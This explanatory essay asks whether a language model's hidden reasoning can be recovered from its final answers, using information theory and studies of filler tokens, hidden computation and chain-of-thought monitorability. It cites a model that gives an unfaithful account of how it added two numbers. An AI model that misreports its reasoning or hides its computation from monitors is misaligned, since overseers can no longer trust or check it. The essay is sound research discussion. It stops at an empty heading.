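# Can a language model's reasoning be recovered from its final outputs?

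## What would it mean to recover a model's reasoning?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developer trains a network of numerical weights on a large body of writing to predict how likely each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) is, given the text so far. To produce a reply, software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network on the longer text, repeating these steps until the reply ends.

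Since OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024, developers have trained models to write out some working before they answer. Given a hard question, such a model writes text in which it restates the problem, tries an approach, checks intermediate results and drops what fails. Researchers call this text the chain of thought, or reasoning trace. The network takes in the trace at every step of generating the answer, so the trace can change the answer. Answers usually improve on mathematics and programming tasks.

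The trace is ordinary text. *What Is Reasoning* (Ronacher, 2026) shows how gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, formats a reply. A special marker opens an "analysis" channel for the working, and another opens the "final" channel for the answer. Software reads the markers and sends the two parts to different places. The same network generates both, and only training keeps the working out of the answer.

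### What reaches the user

The user of a commercial model receives the final output, which is the answer without the trace, and sometimes a reasoning summary, which is a shortened version of the trace. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, OpenAI has kept the raw traces of its reasoning models, except gpt-oss, from the public since 2024, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic have adopted the same policy. *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, confirms that no setting returns the raw text. A different model writes the summary, and on newer Claude models the summary is off unless the developer requests it. The model that answers never receives the summary, so the summary's wording cannot have influenced the answer.

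OpenAI's guide for developers, *Reasoning models*, includes an example of such a summary for a question about the capital of France. The summary mentions wanting to be brief and perhaps adding a hint of the city's charm, but the answer is a single plain sentence that mentions neither. How much summary a user gets also depends on the product. In a forum thread titled *Codex, I miss the reasoning summaries*, a user describes giving the same OpenAI model the same coin-weighing puzzle twice and requesting a detailed summary each time. Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, returned five headings, while the paid API returned full paragraphs and billed the user for 2,588 reasoning tokens.

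Outsiders use those bills to learn the length of text they cannot read. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the facts of European Court of Human Rights cases on freedom of expression and asked it to write a legal assessment and predict whether the Court had found a violation. They tried a plain prompt, one with a four-step legal test written by an expert, and one with a test the model itself had written from the Court's official guide. The token counts are means over 22 cases.

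| Prompt | Hidden reasoning (tokens) | Visible answer (tokens) | Empty summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1,709 | 1,341 | 50% |
| Expert's test | 2,016 | 963 | 20% |
| Test drawn from the guide | 3,550 | 1,230 | 7% |

The hidden text was between 1.3 and 2.9 times as long as the visible answer, and with the plain prompt half the calls returned no summary. The paper attributes part of the high figure for the guide to a higher effort setting, but it lists only "medium" for GPT-5.4. These results cover one model on a small set of cases, and the hidden share is probably low by current standards because a legal assessment is a long answer. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that reasoning tokens made up a median of 94.7% of the cost of reasoning-enabled runs across a range of benchmarks.

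Google's documentation describes Gemini's visible thoughts as a summary and says that Google bills for the full text behind them, so the count of thinking tokens should exceed the length of the visible thoughts. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports such a gap for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with an average of 1,687 thinking tokens counted and roughly 359 in the visible thoughts. The paper suggests that the count may include steps the model never put into text, but summarization is a simpler explanation.

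### Three things one might recover

People who ask for "the model's reasoning" may want a valid derivation of the answer, the text of the trace, or the dependencies in the underlying computation. These differ even for a simple question in Anthropic's documentation, which asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 (the answer is 21).

A derivation is a series of steps that leads correctly from the question to the answer, whoever writes it. Euclid's method supplies one. Divide the larger number by the smaller, then divide the smaller by the remainder, and go on until nothing is left over:

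1071 = 2 × 462 + 147  
462 = 3 × 147 + 21  
147 = 7 × 21 + 0

In Euclid's algorithm, each division leaves the common divisors unchanged, so the last nonzero remainder is the greatest common divisor. A schoolteacher could write this explanation without knowing that a language model had been given the question.

The text of the trace, by contrast, is specific to one run of one model. The summary in Anthropic's example contains the same three divisions, but correct arithmetic doesn't show whether the raw text behind it contained only those lines or also included a false start or a different method that the model dropped halfway.

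The underlying computation is the set of numerical operations inside the network that produce each token, whether or not any text describes them. An intermediate dependency exists where one step or input affected a later step or the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues propose testing a statement in a trace by replacing it with its opposite. If the answer stays the same, the statement was, by their test, irrelevant to it.

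Even a perfect copy of the trace may not capture all of a model's reasoning, because some of the computation may not be visible in the text. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 frontier models on three synthetic tasks and let them use filler tokens unrelated to the problem. Many of the models became more accurate, by up to 13 percentage points. With filler, Claude Opus 4.5 could also satisfy a hidden arithmetic condition without getting worse at its main task. The filler means nothing to a reader, but the network performs further operations at every extra token. These results show that such computation can affect an answer, but the tasks were artificial, so they provide little evidence of how often it does in ordinary use.

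Conversely, a sentence in the output may have had no effect on the model's answer. One of the court cases concerned a Turkish prison that withheld internet printouts from a prisoner. With the expert's test in its prompt, GPT-5.4 wrote that the facts strongly supported a finding that the interference was unlawful. Under that test, an unlawful interference is a violation and the remaining steps are unnecessary, but GPT-5.4 went through them anyway. A reader can't tell from the text whether the remark about lawfulness influenced the final prediction.

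### A proof and how someone found it

Mathematics is the best case for relying on the final output, because a proof contains its full justification. The three divisions above prove that the answer is 21, so a reader can verify it by checking them alone.

If a model is asked for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 and writes three lines of Euclid's method, those lines do not establish how it got the answer. It could have factorised both numbers (1071 = 3 × 3 × 7 × 17 and 462 = 2 × 3 × 7 × 11), picked out the shared 3 and 7, and then written up Euclid's method because textbooks present it that way. It could also have reproduced a worked example from its training data. Either process could produce the same three lines as actually using Euclid's method.

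The same issue arose with a much larger proof in May 2026, when an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a well-known open question about how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the company had released the chain of thought. The magazine notes that the release was actually a "rewritten summary", which two human experts produced with the help of Codex. Outsiders can check the proof without the original chain of thought, but they cannot tell what the summary changed or left out about how the model found it.

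Outside mathematics, a justification rarely settles the question so completely, so the process behind it becomes more interesting. Raina and colleagues compare the hidden reasoning to a court's undisclosed deliberations. Judges publish reasons that must stand up on their own, and nobody expects the judgment to be a transcript of their deliberations. In the study, however, the thoroughness of the model's assessment had almost no correlation with whether its prediction was right (r = 0.08). The Court had found a violation in 77% of the cases, and with two of the three prompts the model's predictions were exactly as accurate as always answering "violation". With the plain prompt, the model got one more case right than that.

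Raina and colleagues conclude that the accuracy reflects the majority outcome and not the legal test. That fits the numbers, though it is hard to be sure with only 22 cases. If they are right, the model wrote out the steps of a legal argument, but its answers came in large part from a general tendency to find a "violation". The reasons in such an assessment may still be good ones that support the answer, but it takes separate evidence to show that they produced it.

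### Two investigators

How much someone can recover also depends on what information they have. An outsider with only the question and the final output can look for a derivation of the answer and check it. They can also guess at the trace, but an answer leaves out most of the steps that led to it, so many different traces would fit.

Suppose an investigator also has the model's weights, the full prompt (including any instructions from the developer) and the random choices made in picking each token. They can then rerun the model with the same input and choices and recover the trace word for word, as long as the hardware and software repeat the arithmetic exactly. The rerun also produces every intermediate number in the network, but it doesn't directly show which of those numbers the answer depended on. To find that out, the investigator has to change something and see whether the answer changes.

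Most people fall somewhere between these two investigators. A paying customer may have a summary and a token count. They may also hold the whole trace in an encrypted form they cannot read, which OpenAI and Anthropic both return so that the customer's software can send it back with the next request. Someone who runs gpt-oss on their own machine can read the raw trace. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells those who host the model to return the raw trace by default, and notes that OpenAI's own hosted models do not offer it. For a closed model, only the provider, or someone the provider lets in, can be the second investigator. A claim that a model's reasoning "can't be recovered" may therefore be true only for its users, not for the company that runs it.

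### Faithfulness, completeness and plausibility

Someone without the trace can still ask for an explanation. An explanation is post-hoc if it is produced after the answer, whether by the same model, another model or a separate method. The legal assessments are a borderline case because the prompt put the assessment before the yes-or-no prediction, but both came after the hidden trace, where the model may already have reached its prediction.

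Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the answer. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a reader, and it can be high when faithfulness is low. Barez and colleagues recount a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59. Some of the model's components worked like a lookup table for numbers of roughly that size, while others carried out the calculation. When asked how it had found the sum, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Most readers would believe that explanation, though many would find an accurate account of the lookup table odd.

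Completeness is the degree to which an explanation reports the influences that mattered. A faithful explanation can be incomplete. Suppose a model picks option B in a multiple-choice test partly because of the evidence in the question and partly because B was the right answer in all the earlier examples. If its explanation gives only the evidence, everything in it is true, but a reader who relied on it would fail to predict how the model answers when someone reorders the options.

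An explanation can also be complete but unfaithful. Barez and colleagues describe a question about the perimeter of a right triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm, to which someone adds the false hint that the sides sum to 32. Suppose the model copies the 32, then explains that it applied Pythagoras' theorem, added up the sides and compared the total with the hint. This explanation includes everything that affected the answer, since it mentions the hint, but it also attributes the answer to a calculation that had no effect on it.

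Definitions of faithfulness vary. Barez and colleagues define it to include completeness and sound logic, so a model that reached its answer by a fallacy and openly reported the fallacy would not count as faithful. The narrower sense has the advantage that an explanation can accurately report bad reasoning and still count as faithful. The narrower sense also makes clear that a reader can judge an explanation's plausibility just by reading it, but needs outside evidence to check its faithfulness and completeness, which are claims about the run that produced the answer.

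## What does a final answer lose about the steps behind it?

Different reasoning can end in the same answer. A model might work out 17 × 24 as 340 + 68 or as 240 + 168, and get 408 either way. Someone who sees only the question and the answer can't tell which sum the model used. Better tools wouldn't help, because the question and answer are identical in both cases.

The argument requires only that two different sequences of steps, both of which the model might really have taken, end in the same text. Reasoning traces nearly always meet this condition, since a trace can usually change by a word or a whole sentence without affecting the answer. The argument therefore applies even when the reasoning is short and the model isn't hiding anything.

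The argument rules out certainty about a single run, but good guesses are still possible. If the model uses 340 + 68 in 99 runs out of 100, anyone who knows this can name the right steps 99% of the time without looking at the answer. How much can be recovered also depends on what is being recovered, because an answer may leave little doubt about the method but a lot about the wording of the trace. To state how much an answer reveals, we need a way to measure uncertainty.

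### Entropy and mutual information

Call the question X, the reasoning R and the final answer Y. R can stand for the exact text of the trace or, more coarsely, for the method. Imagine an observer who knows how often the model takes each route. Entropy measures how uncertain this observer is about R, in bits:

H(R) = −Σ p(r) log₂ p(r)

The sum runs over all possible routes r, and p(r) is the probability of route r. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, four equally likely routes have two bits, and a route that is certain has zero.

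H(R | X) is the entropy that remains, on average, when the observer knows the question. H(R | X, Y) is what remains when they have also read the answer. The difference between them is the mutual information, which is the amount that the answer reveals about the reasoning:

I(R; Y | X) = H(R | X) − H(R | X, Y)

There is a limit to how large this can be. The observer's total uncertainty about the reasoning and the answer is the same whichever of them they learn first:

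H(R | X) + H(Y | X, R) = H(Y | X) + H(R | X, Y)

Rearranging this gives a second expression for the mutual information:

I(R; Y | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, R)

Entropy is never negative, so the last term can only reduce the total, and therefore:

I(R; Y | X) ≤ H(Y | X)

An answer can't reveal more about the reasoning than the observer's uncertainty about the answer before reading it.

If the model always gets this product right, the question fixes the answer, so H(Y | X) is zero and so is the mutual information. The observer could have written down "408" in advance, so they learn nothing about the steps from reading it. They may still identify the steps correctly, but only because they already know how models tend to multiply. Software has the same limit, since nothing it computes from the question and the answer can contain more information about that particular run than the answer did.

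The relevant answer here is the one the model gives, not the correct one. An observer may be quite unsure what the model will write in response to a hard question, even if the question has only one right answer.

### Four ways to multiply 17 by 24

Suppose the model has four routes to the product, with these (invented) probabilities:

| Route | Working | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Split 24 | 17 × 20 + 17 × 4 = 340 + 68 | 1/2 |
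| Split 17 | 10 × 24 + 7 × 24 = 240 + 168 | 1/4 |
| Round 24 up | 17 × 25 − 17 = 425 − 17 | 1/8 |
| Round 17 up | 20 × 24 − 3 × 24 = 480 − 72 | 1/8 |

Before the observer reads the answer, their uncertainty is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits.

Suppose also that the model only makes mistakes when it rounds 17 up. That route ends in a subtraction with borrowing, and half the time the model takes off the borrowed ten twice and gets 398. So 398 appears in one run out of 16. An observer who sees it knows that the model rounded 17 up, which removes all 1.75 bits of uncertainty about the route.

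The other 15 runs end in 408. Given that answer, the probabilities of the four routes become 8/15, 4/15, 2/15 and 1/15, and the uncertainty drops only slightly, to 1.64 bits. Averaged over all the runs, the answer removes about 0.21 of the original 1.75 bits of uncertainty.

The bound in this example is 0.34 bits, the entropy of an answer that is 408 in 15 runs out of 16. The actual figure is lower because knowing the route doesn't remove all the uncertainty about the answer. An observer who knew that the model had rounded 17 up still couldn't predict whether it would make a mistake.

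An observer who always guesses the most common route is right in 50% of runs. If they read the answer first and change their guess when they see 398, they are right in 56%.

### Why errors and long outputs reveal more

In the example, all the routes lead to the correct answer but only one leads to 398, so the wrong answer reveals which route the model took. This is common because a wrong answer often requires a specific mistake, and that mistake is often possible in only one method. Teachers rely on this when they mark arithmetic. But if all four routes had produced 398 equally often, the mistake would have revealed nothing about which one the model took. An investigator can learn more by asking many questions, because methods that give the same answer for one product may make different mistakes on others.

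An answer's length also limits how much it can reveal about the reasoning. A yes-or-no answer has at most one bit of entropy, so it reveals at most one bit. In the court cases that Raina and colleagues gave to GPT-5.4, this limit applied to the prediction of "violation" or "no violation", however long the hidden trace was, while the written assessment could reveal far more.

Proofs, programs and essays can also contain details that a reader couldn't have predicted from the question, and some of these details depend on how the model reached its answer. For example, a proof may use one lemma where another would have worked, and a program may contain an unused helper function left over from an approach the model abandoned.

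But a large H(Y | X) only raises the limit on how much the answer can reveal about the trace. Software picks each token partly at random, so a model could write two differently worded essays from the same trace, and those differences would reveal nothing about it. Extra lines can also mislead readers about how the model got its answer, as when it finds a greatest common divisor by factorising and then writes out Euclid's method. But if a model copied its whole trace into the answer, nothing in the trace would be lost.

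### From a large internal state to one token

Even the complete trace doesn't contain every step. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. To produce a token, the software converts the most recent token into a long list of numbers, which each layer in turn updates using stored results from earlier positions in the text. The network turns the final list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks a token. This trip through the layers is called a forward pass. The next pass starts at the first layer with the token the software just picked.

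The final list can hold far more information than the token. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* that a token carries at most log₂|V| bits, where |V| is the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, the limit is about 17.6 bits. A list of 4,096 numbers stored at 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits. These sizes are only illustrative, and much of the list may be redundant, but most of the distinctions it can represent can't fit into one token.

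A final answer loses, among other things, the tokens the software didn't pick. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) notes that the final state preserves more about the possible continuations than the sampled token does. Suppose the network gives "340" a probability of 51% and "480" 49% as the start of its working. If the software picks "340", the reader sees the beginning of one method and no sign that the model was nearly as likely to use another.

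The model stores intermediate results from each layer that the reader doesn't see, and later passes can use them. However, Wang and colleagues explain that only higher layers can read a given layer's result, and that the network never stores the top layer's output. The model must write a result as a token to send it back to the bottom layer for further work, or else compute it again. This is one reason writing out steps helps a model with hard problems. Steps can still stay unwritten, because higher layers can use a stored result without any text.

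The text doesn't include the model's internal states, but someone who can rerun the model on the same tokens can recompute them, because a forward pass involves no randomness.

### Reasoning behind meaningless tokens

Baherwani and colleagues used filler experiments to test whether this unwritten computation changes answers. The model had to multiply two four-digit numbers, evaluate expressions with five to seven nested operations, such as ((1 + 3) − (15 % 7)) × 2, or count the variables in a code snippet. It received ten solved examples and then a question, which it had to answer immediately.

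To compare 13 models, the researchers inserted the numbers from 1 to 100 between each question and its answer, in both the examples and the test. The baseline prompt was the same without the numbers. Where a provider allowed it, they also wrote "Answer:" into the model's reply, after the filler, so that the model couldn't write out any working first. Every question had the same filler, so the filler contained no information about the problem. The researchers left out variable counting because most of the models were already close to perfect at it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of the models on the same 1,000 problems per task.

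| Model | Nested arithmetic, without → with filler | Multiplication, without → with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 → 57.0 | 71.8 → 81.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 → 61.7 | 96.0 → 97.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5 → 40.2 | 61.0 → 65.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 → 32.7 | 70.6 → 77.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 → 14.1 | 77.0 → 82.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 → 9.7 | 69.6 → 69.2 |

The largest gain in the 13-model comparison, which is not in this table, is probably inflated. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 61.7% to 91.7% on nested arithmetic, but Anthropic doesn't let users write the start of that model's reply, and the model wrote out its reasoning in about 90% of cases despite instructions not to. The researchers discarded those answers, so the remaining problems were probably the easier ones.

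In the paper's hidden arithmetic condition, the researchers told Opus 4.5 to multiply two numbers but to reply "N/A" if the product was odd. When the product was odd, it replied "N/A" 33.5% of the time without filler and 44.5% with filler. Filler gave no significant gain in two harder conditions, which were based on remainders after division by 3 and by 7.

It isn't clear that the models always use the filler to work on the problem. Opus 4.5's results suggest that it does, because its multiplication accuracy rose from 71.8% to 80.7% when the researchers repeated the word "pause" after the question, but only to 73.4% when they repeated it before the question. In a test without solved examples, counting filler raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%, but accuracy was still 60.7% when the researchers blocked the filler positions from reading anything before them, including the question.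 The network couldn't have been working on the question at those positions. Higher accuracy with filler is therefore weak evidence of hidden reasoning unless someone also examines what happens inside the network.

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) examined DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, whose weights are public. One task was to add two numerical facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon (74 and 6), with a row of dots as filler between the question and the answer. Filler helped DeepSeek V3 only a little on this task, but it raised the model's accuracy on systems of equations from 31% to 61%.

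The researchers converted the internal states at the filler positions into the tokens they most resembled, then used another language model to interpret those tokens. They recovered the unwritten intermediate values 82% to 94% of the time, depending on the model and the task. In the two-fact sums, the first number tended to appear in the early dots, the second in later ones, and the total just before the answer. When DeepSeek V3 got the sum wrong, both numbers were present but the total was missing. A reader who sees only a wrong total can't tell whether the model failed to retrieve an atomic number or failed to add the two numbers.

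These states also affected the answers. On a task that required one fact, the researchers copied the states at the dots from one run into another. The first run's answer rose from about 96th to 11th among the second run's candidates and became the output in 13% of cases. The tasks all had clear intermediate values to look for, so the recovery rates may be much lower for less orderly reasoning.

### How long unwritten reasoning can be

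*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes a way to measure how much a model can do between one written token and the next. The measure is the length of the longest chain of simple operations, each depending on the result of the one before, that a network can complete without passing through readable text. Operations that can run in parallel add little to this length. For example, a network can add 1,024 numbers in 10 rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on.

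By one calculation, the smallest of Google's Gemma 3 models can chain together at most 4,490 operations without passing through the text, and the largest at most 11,662. An operation here is something like a single addition or multiplication, so a recognisable step of reasoning may take a great many. A calculation that needs a longer chain has to pass through the text at some point. This is a good reason to expect the traces of hard problems to contain a substantial part of the reasoning, although it doesn't guarantee that a reader will understand them.

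The limit depends on the design of the network. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar measure and finds that it has grown slowly in open-weight models, with no model scoring above 17,000. Two design changes could raise this depth sharply. A looped transformer sends its state through the same layers several times before producing a token, and each loop adds to the depth. The full-bandwidth transformer of Wang and colleagues passes the whole top-layer state to the next step along with the token, so a chain of unwritten computation can continue for the length of the reply. As a result, their billion-weight test models often wrote shorter reasoning.

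Kahn (2026) reported in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* that OpenAI used looping in part of GPT-6 Astra. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues note that Astra's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier OpenAI models. They think greater depth may be part of the cause, but the public evidence doesn't settle whether it is.

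### Search and evaluation in AlphaGo

Some reasoning is hard to write down even when there is plenty of room. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combines a search through possible moves with neural networks that evaluate positions. The search explores sequences of moves and replies, and a Go player can read and check the board positions in each sequence.

AlphaGo evaluates a position with a network that returns a number estimating the chance of winning from there. The number depends on weights that training adjusted over a huge number of games, with no short list of reasons behind it. If AlphaGo printed every line it had searched and every evaluation, a player could follow the whole search and still not know why one position scored 0.62 and another 0.48.

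A programmer could justify each of AlphaGo's moves by having it print a few lines of play that agree with the network's evaluation. The lines might be sound, and they might convince a strong player. But if the move came from the evaluation and not from those lines, refuting one of them wouldn't change the move.

In a language model, one network both chooses the steps and carries them out, so the two are harder to separate. A trace for 17 × 24 might open with "round 17 up to 20". A reader can check the arithmetic that follows, but the choice to round came from a forward pass, and the trace may not include a reason for it.

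## Is a reasoning trace incompressible, and would that make it unrecoverable?

The entropy bound describes averages over many runs. A related argument is that a single trace contains more information than a short string can hold, so nobody can recover it from the answer. Wedel (2025), in *Contextual Memory Intelligence*, makes a version of this argument about decisions that organisations make with the help of AI. Wedel suggests that L(C|O) ≈ L(C), where C is the full history behind a decision, including assumptions and rejected options, O is the output, and L is the length of the shortest description. This would mean that the history takes almost as long to describe to someone who has the output as to someone who doesn't.

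Wedel offers this as a plausibility argument, not a theorem. The formula comes from Kolmogorov complexity theory, which is precise enough to test the argument.

### The shortest program that prints a string

The Kolmogorov complexity K(s) of a string s is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints s and stops. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity because a one-line loop prints them. A string is incompressible if it has no description much shorter than itself, which is almost certainly true of two million coin tosses written as zeros and ones.

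Conditional complexity, K(s | z), is the length of the shortest program that prints s when it receives z as input. K(s | s) is close to zero, since the program only has to copy its input.

These lengths depend on the programming language, but only up to a constant, because any general-purpose language can run an interpreter for any other. Changing the language adds at most the length of the interpreter, whatever the string. Theorists usually ignore this constant because it doesn't grow with the string, but it can matter a great deal for a string of a few thousand bits. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) notes that an object has trivially small complexity in a language with a built-in command for it. A language with a particular language model built in would likewise have short programs for that model's typical outputs, and the constant separating it from an ordinary language could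 be billions of bits, the size of the model's weights. When we state a trace's complexity, we therefore have to specify whether the program receives the weights.

No program can compute K for every string. If one could, someone could use it to write a short program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one with a complexity above a million bits. That program would be far shorter than a million bits, so the string it printed would have a complexity below a million bits, a contradiction. Compressing a string proves that it has a short description, but no general method can prove that a long string has none.

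Most strings are incompressible because there are too few short programs to produce them all. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits. Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than one in 1,024 of these strings can be compressed by more than ten bits.

The count doesn't show that traces are incompressible, because a trace is ordinary text, which has more patterns than a typical string. *LLMZip* (2023) used Meta's LLaMA-7B model to compress a megabyte of English text to about 0.71 bits per character, while a plain text file normally uses 8. A trace is certainly compressible in this sense, so the argument has to be that no description of it is as short as the answer.

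### How much the answer can save

Call the question x, the trace t and the answer y. One way to print the trace from the question is to run two programs in turn. The first prints the answer from the question and takes K(y | x) bits. The second prints the trace from the question and the answer, and takes K(t | x, y) bits. A few extra bits mark where the first program ends, and their number grows only with the logarithm of its length. The shortest program for the trace can't be longer than this pair, so, leaving out the logarithmic term:

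K(t | x) ≤ K(y | x) + K(t | x, y)

Rearranging this gives the bound:

K(t | x, y) ≥ K(t | x) − K(y | x)

Knowing the answer therefore shortens the description of the trace by at most about the length of the answer's own description. This bound has the same form as the entropy bound but applies to each individual trace.

The saving is often close to this maximum. A trace usually ends by stating the answer, so it contains nearly all the information in the answer. The answer must then contain the same amount of information about the trace, again up to a logarithmic term, by a theorem called the symmetry of information.

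### A trace of 2,000 bits

As a numerical example of the bound, suppose the program receives the model as well as the question. A token that the model gave probability p carries −log₂ p bits of surprise, so a token with probability one half carries one bit and a nearly certain token carries almost none. If a trace has 2,000 tokens and averages one bit per token, the model's probability of writing exactly that trace was 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰.

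Pass (2026) shows in *The Value of a Prompt* that this total surprise is also the length of a program, if the language model serves as the machine that runs it. The program encodes the model's random choices as a single number between 0 and 1. Each possible text has its own interval of these numbers, as wide as the text's probability. To make the model write a particular text, the program must supply enough binary digits that every number starting with them lies in that text's interval. Pass proves that the digits needed are never fewer than the total surprise and exceed it by less than two. The whole trace therefore fits into about 2,000 bits, or 250 bytes.

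Suppose the answer is a six-digit number. There are about a million of these, so 20 bits are enough to specify one. By the bound, a program that receives the answer still needs about 1,980 bits to print the trace. The answer shortens the description by 1%, and someone who knows the model perfectly would still have to choose among something like 2¹⁹⁸⁰ possible traces.

One bit per token is probably too high. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured the entropy, or average surprise, at more than a million token positions while Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, worked on competition mathematics. Entropy was below 0.01 for about half the tokens and above 0.672 for only 20%. If the paper uses natural logarithms, as is usual in machine learning, 0.672 is just under one bit, so the average is at least about 0.2 bits per token. A 2,000-token trace would then hold at least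 about 400 bits, and a 20-bit answer would leave most of them undetermined.

### Runs with a short description

If the software makes a fresh random choice for every token, as if by tossing coins, the 2,000 bits are very likely close to the trace's true complexity, and Wedel's formula holds because 1,980 is nearly 2,000. But software doesn't usually choose tokens this way.

Under greedy decoding, the software always picks the most probable token, so the model and the prompt determine the entire trace. A short program can print the trace by running the model on the prompt. Given the model and the prompt, the trace's complexity is therefore a small constant, even if the surprise of its tokens adds up to hundreds of bits. That total is the length of one possible description of the trace, and the program is a much shorter description.

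Greedy decoding also shows that Wedel's formula, L(C|O) ≈ L(C), doesn't express what it is meant to. Given the model and the question, the trace has almost no complexity with or without the answer, so the formula is true. Yet anyone with the model and the prompt can recover the trace exactly. The formula means that the output doesn't help recover the trace, which can be true even when the trace is recoverable without the output.

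When software picks tokens at random, it typically uses a pseudorandom generator, a program that turns a short number, called the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. With a 64-bit seed, "run this model on this prompt with this seed" completely describes the trace in about 64 bits plus a constant, rather than 2,000 bits. The software can produce at most 2⁶⁴ different traces for the prompt, even if the model's probabilities allow more.

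This short description is hard to find for an outsider who has the weights and the prompt but not the seed. They would have to try about 18 billion billion seeds, which would take about 585,000 years at a million complete runs per second. Even then, they would not know which trace was the real one. If the six-digit answer comes up in one run out of 2²⁰, about 2⁴⁴ seeds (18 trillion) give that answer, nearly all of them with different traces. The bound gives the same remainder, because 64 − 20 = 44. If the provider kept the seed, it could reproduce the trace in a single run.

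A long answer, by contrast, can determine the trace. Suppose the answer is an essay whose tokens carry 500 bits of surprise, and the same seed controls the choices in both the trace and the essay. The chance that a particular wrong seed produces the same essay is around 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, so almost certainly only the true seed fits. In theory, an outsider with the model, the prompt and the essay could then recover the trace word for word. The only obstacle is the amount of computation the search would take.

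Ordinary Kolmogorov complexity ignores that cost. Pass describes two measures that include it. Time-bounded complexity counts only programs that finish within a set time. Under a time limit, a short key can make a long encrypted message much easier to describe, and the seed works in the same way. Levin's measure, named after the computer scientist Leonid Levin, adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length:

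Kt = program length + log₂(running time)

If one run takes R steps, a program that contains the seed scores about 64 + log₂ R. A program that instead tries every seed until the essay matches is 64 bits shorter but can take up to 2⁶⁴ times as long, so it has about the same score.

Incompressibility given the answer therefore limits recovery by the outsider, but not by someone who can replay the run. If the random choices come from physical noise, there is no seed, so replay requires a record of the choices, which takes about 2,000 bits for this trace.

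Wedel also sketches an argument by contradiction. If the output alone were enough to recover the history, it would have to encode the history, but the history includes elements that the output discarded. This doesn't apply to a model that someone can rerun, because a rerun can produce a rejected option again even if the output contains no sign of it. Wedel also appeals to computational irreducibility, which usually means that the only way to learn a process's outcome is to go through every step. Such a process takes a lot of computation to predict, but irreducibility doesn't prevent anyone from replaying it. The argument is much stronger for organisations, Wedel's main subject, because a committee's discussion has no seed and nobody can run it again.

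### How many bits the gist needs

The 2,000 bits specify the exact wording of the trace, which few people need when they ask how a model got its answer. Pass gives the example of a mathematical proof with a meaningless random string attached. The string can add many bits to the description without changing the mathematics.

Traces contain less extreme versions of this. Many of the highest-entropy tokens in the Qwen3-8B traces were connecting words such as "wait", "however" and "thus". Some of these mark a real change of direction, but the choice between "thus" and "so" also takes up bits. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) constructs one example in which the connecting word is uncertain but the content after it is almost settled, and another in which the uncertainty is in the content. Total entropy doesn't separate the two cases. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for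 Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds no consensus on whether high-entropy tokens mark real forks in the reasoning or just the model's uncertainty. So it is unclear how many of the 2,000 bits concern the reasoning itself.

Experiments on compressing ordinary answers give some idea of how much space exact wording takes up. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) used another model's predictions to compress text from Claude models to between 6.3% and 7.3% of its original size. When they first asked for a succinct rewrite, this fell to between 3.4% and 3.9%.

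They also tried to transfer a solution in ten bits. Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted a problem, asked the larger Claude Opus 4.5 ten yes-or-no questions about its solution, and used the answers to revise its work. Across eight sets of problems, Haiku then solved between 7% and 72% of the problems that it had failed and Opus had solved. But it did nearly as well on most of the sets when it answered its own questions, and on AIME, a mathematics competition, it did better that way (10.8% against 6.9%). Most of the improvement seems to have come from the extra work and not from Opus's answers. The experiment is weak evidence that ten bits can convey a solution, but it shows that a solver can often work out much of a solution by itself.

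The complexity bound might not rule out recovering the gist of a trace. Suppose it takes 10 bits to specify the method a model used, and the answer has 20 bits. By the bound, a program that receives the answer needs at least 10 − 20 = −10 bits to name the method, which is true of every program. The answer might therefore reveal the method completely or not at all. To find out, one has to know which methods lead to which answers, as in the example of 17 × 24.

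### Short answers that take long to compute

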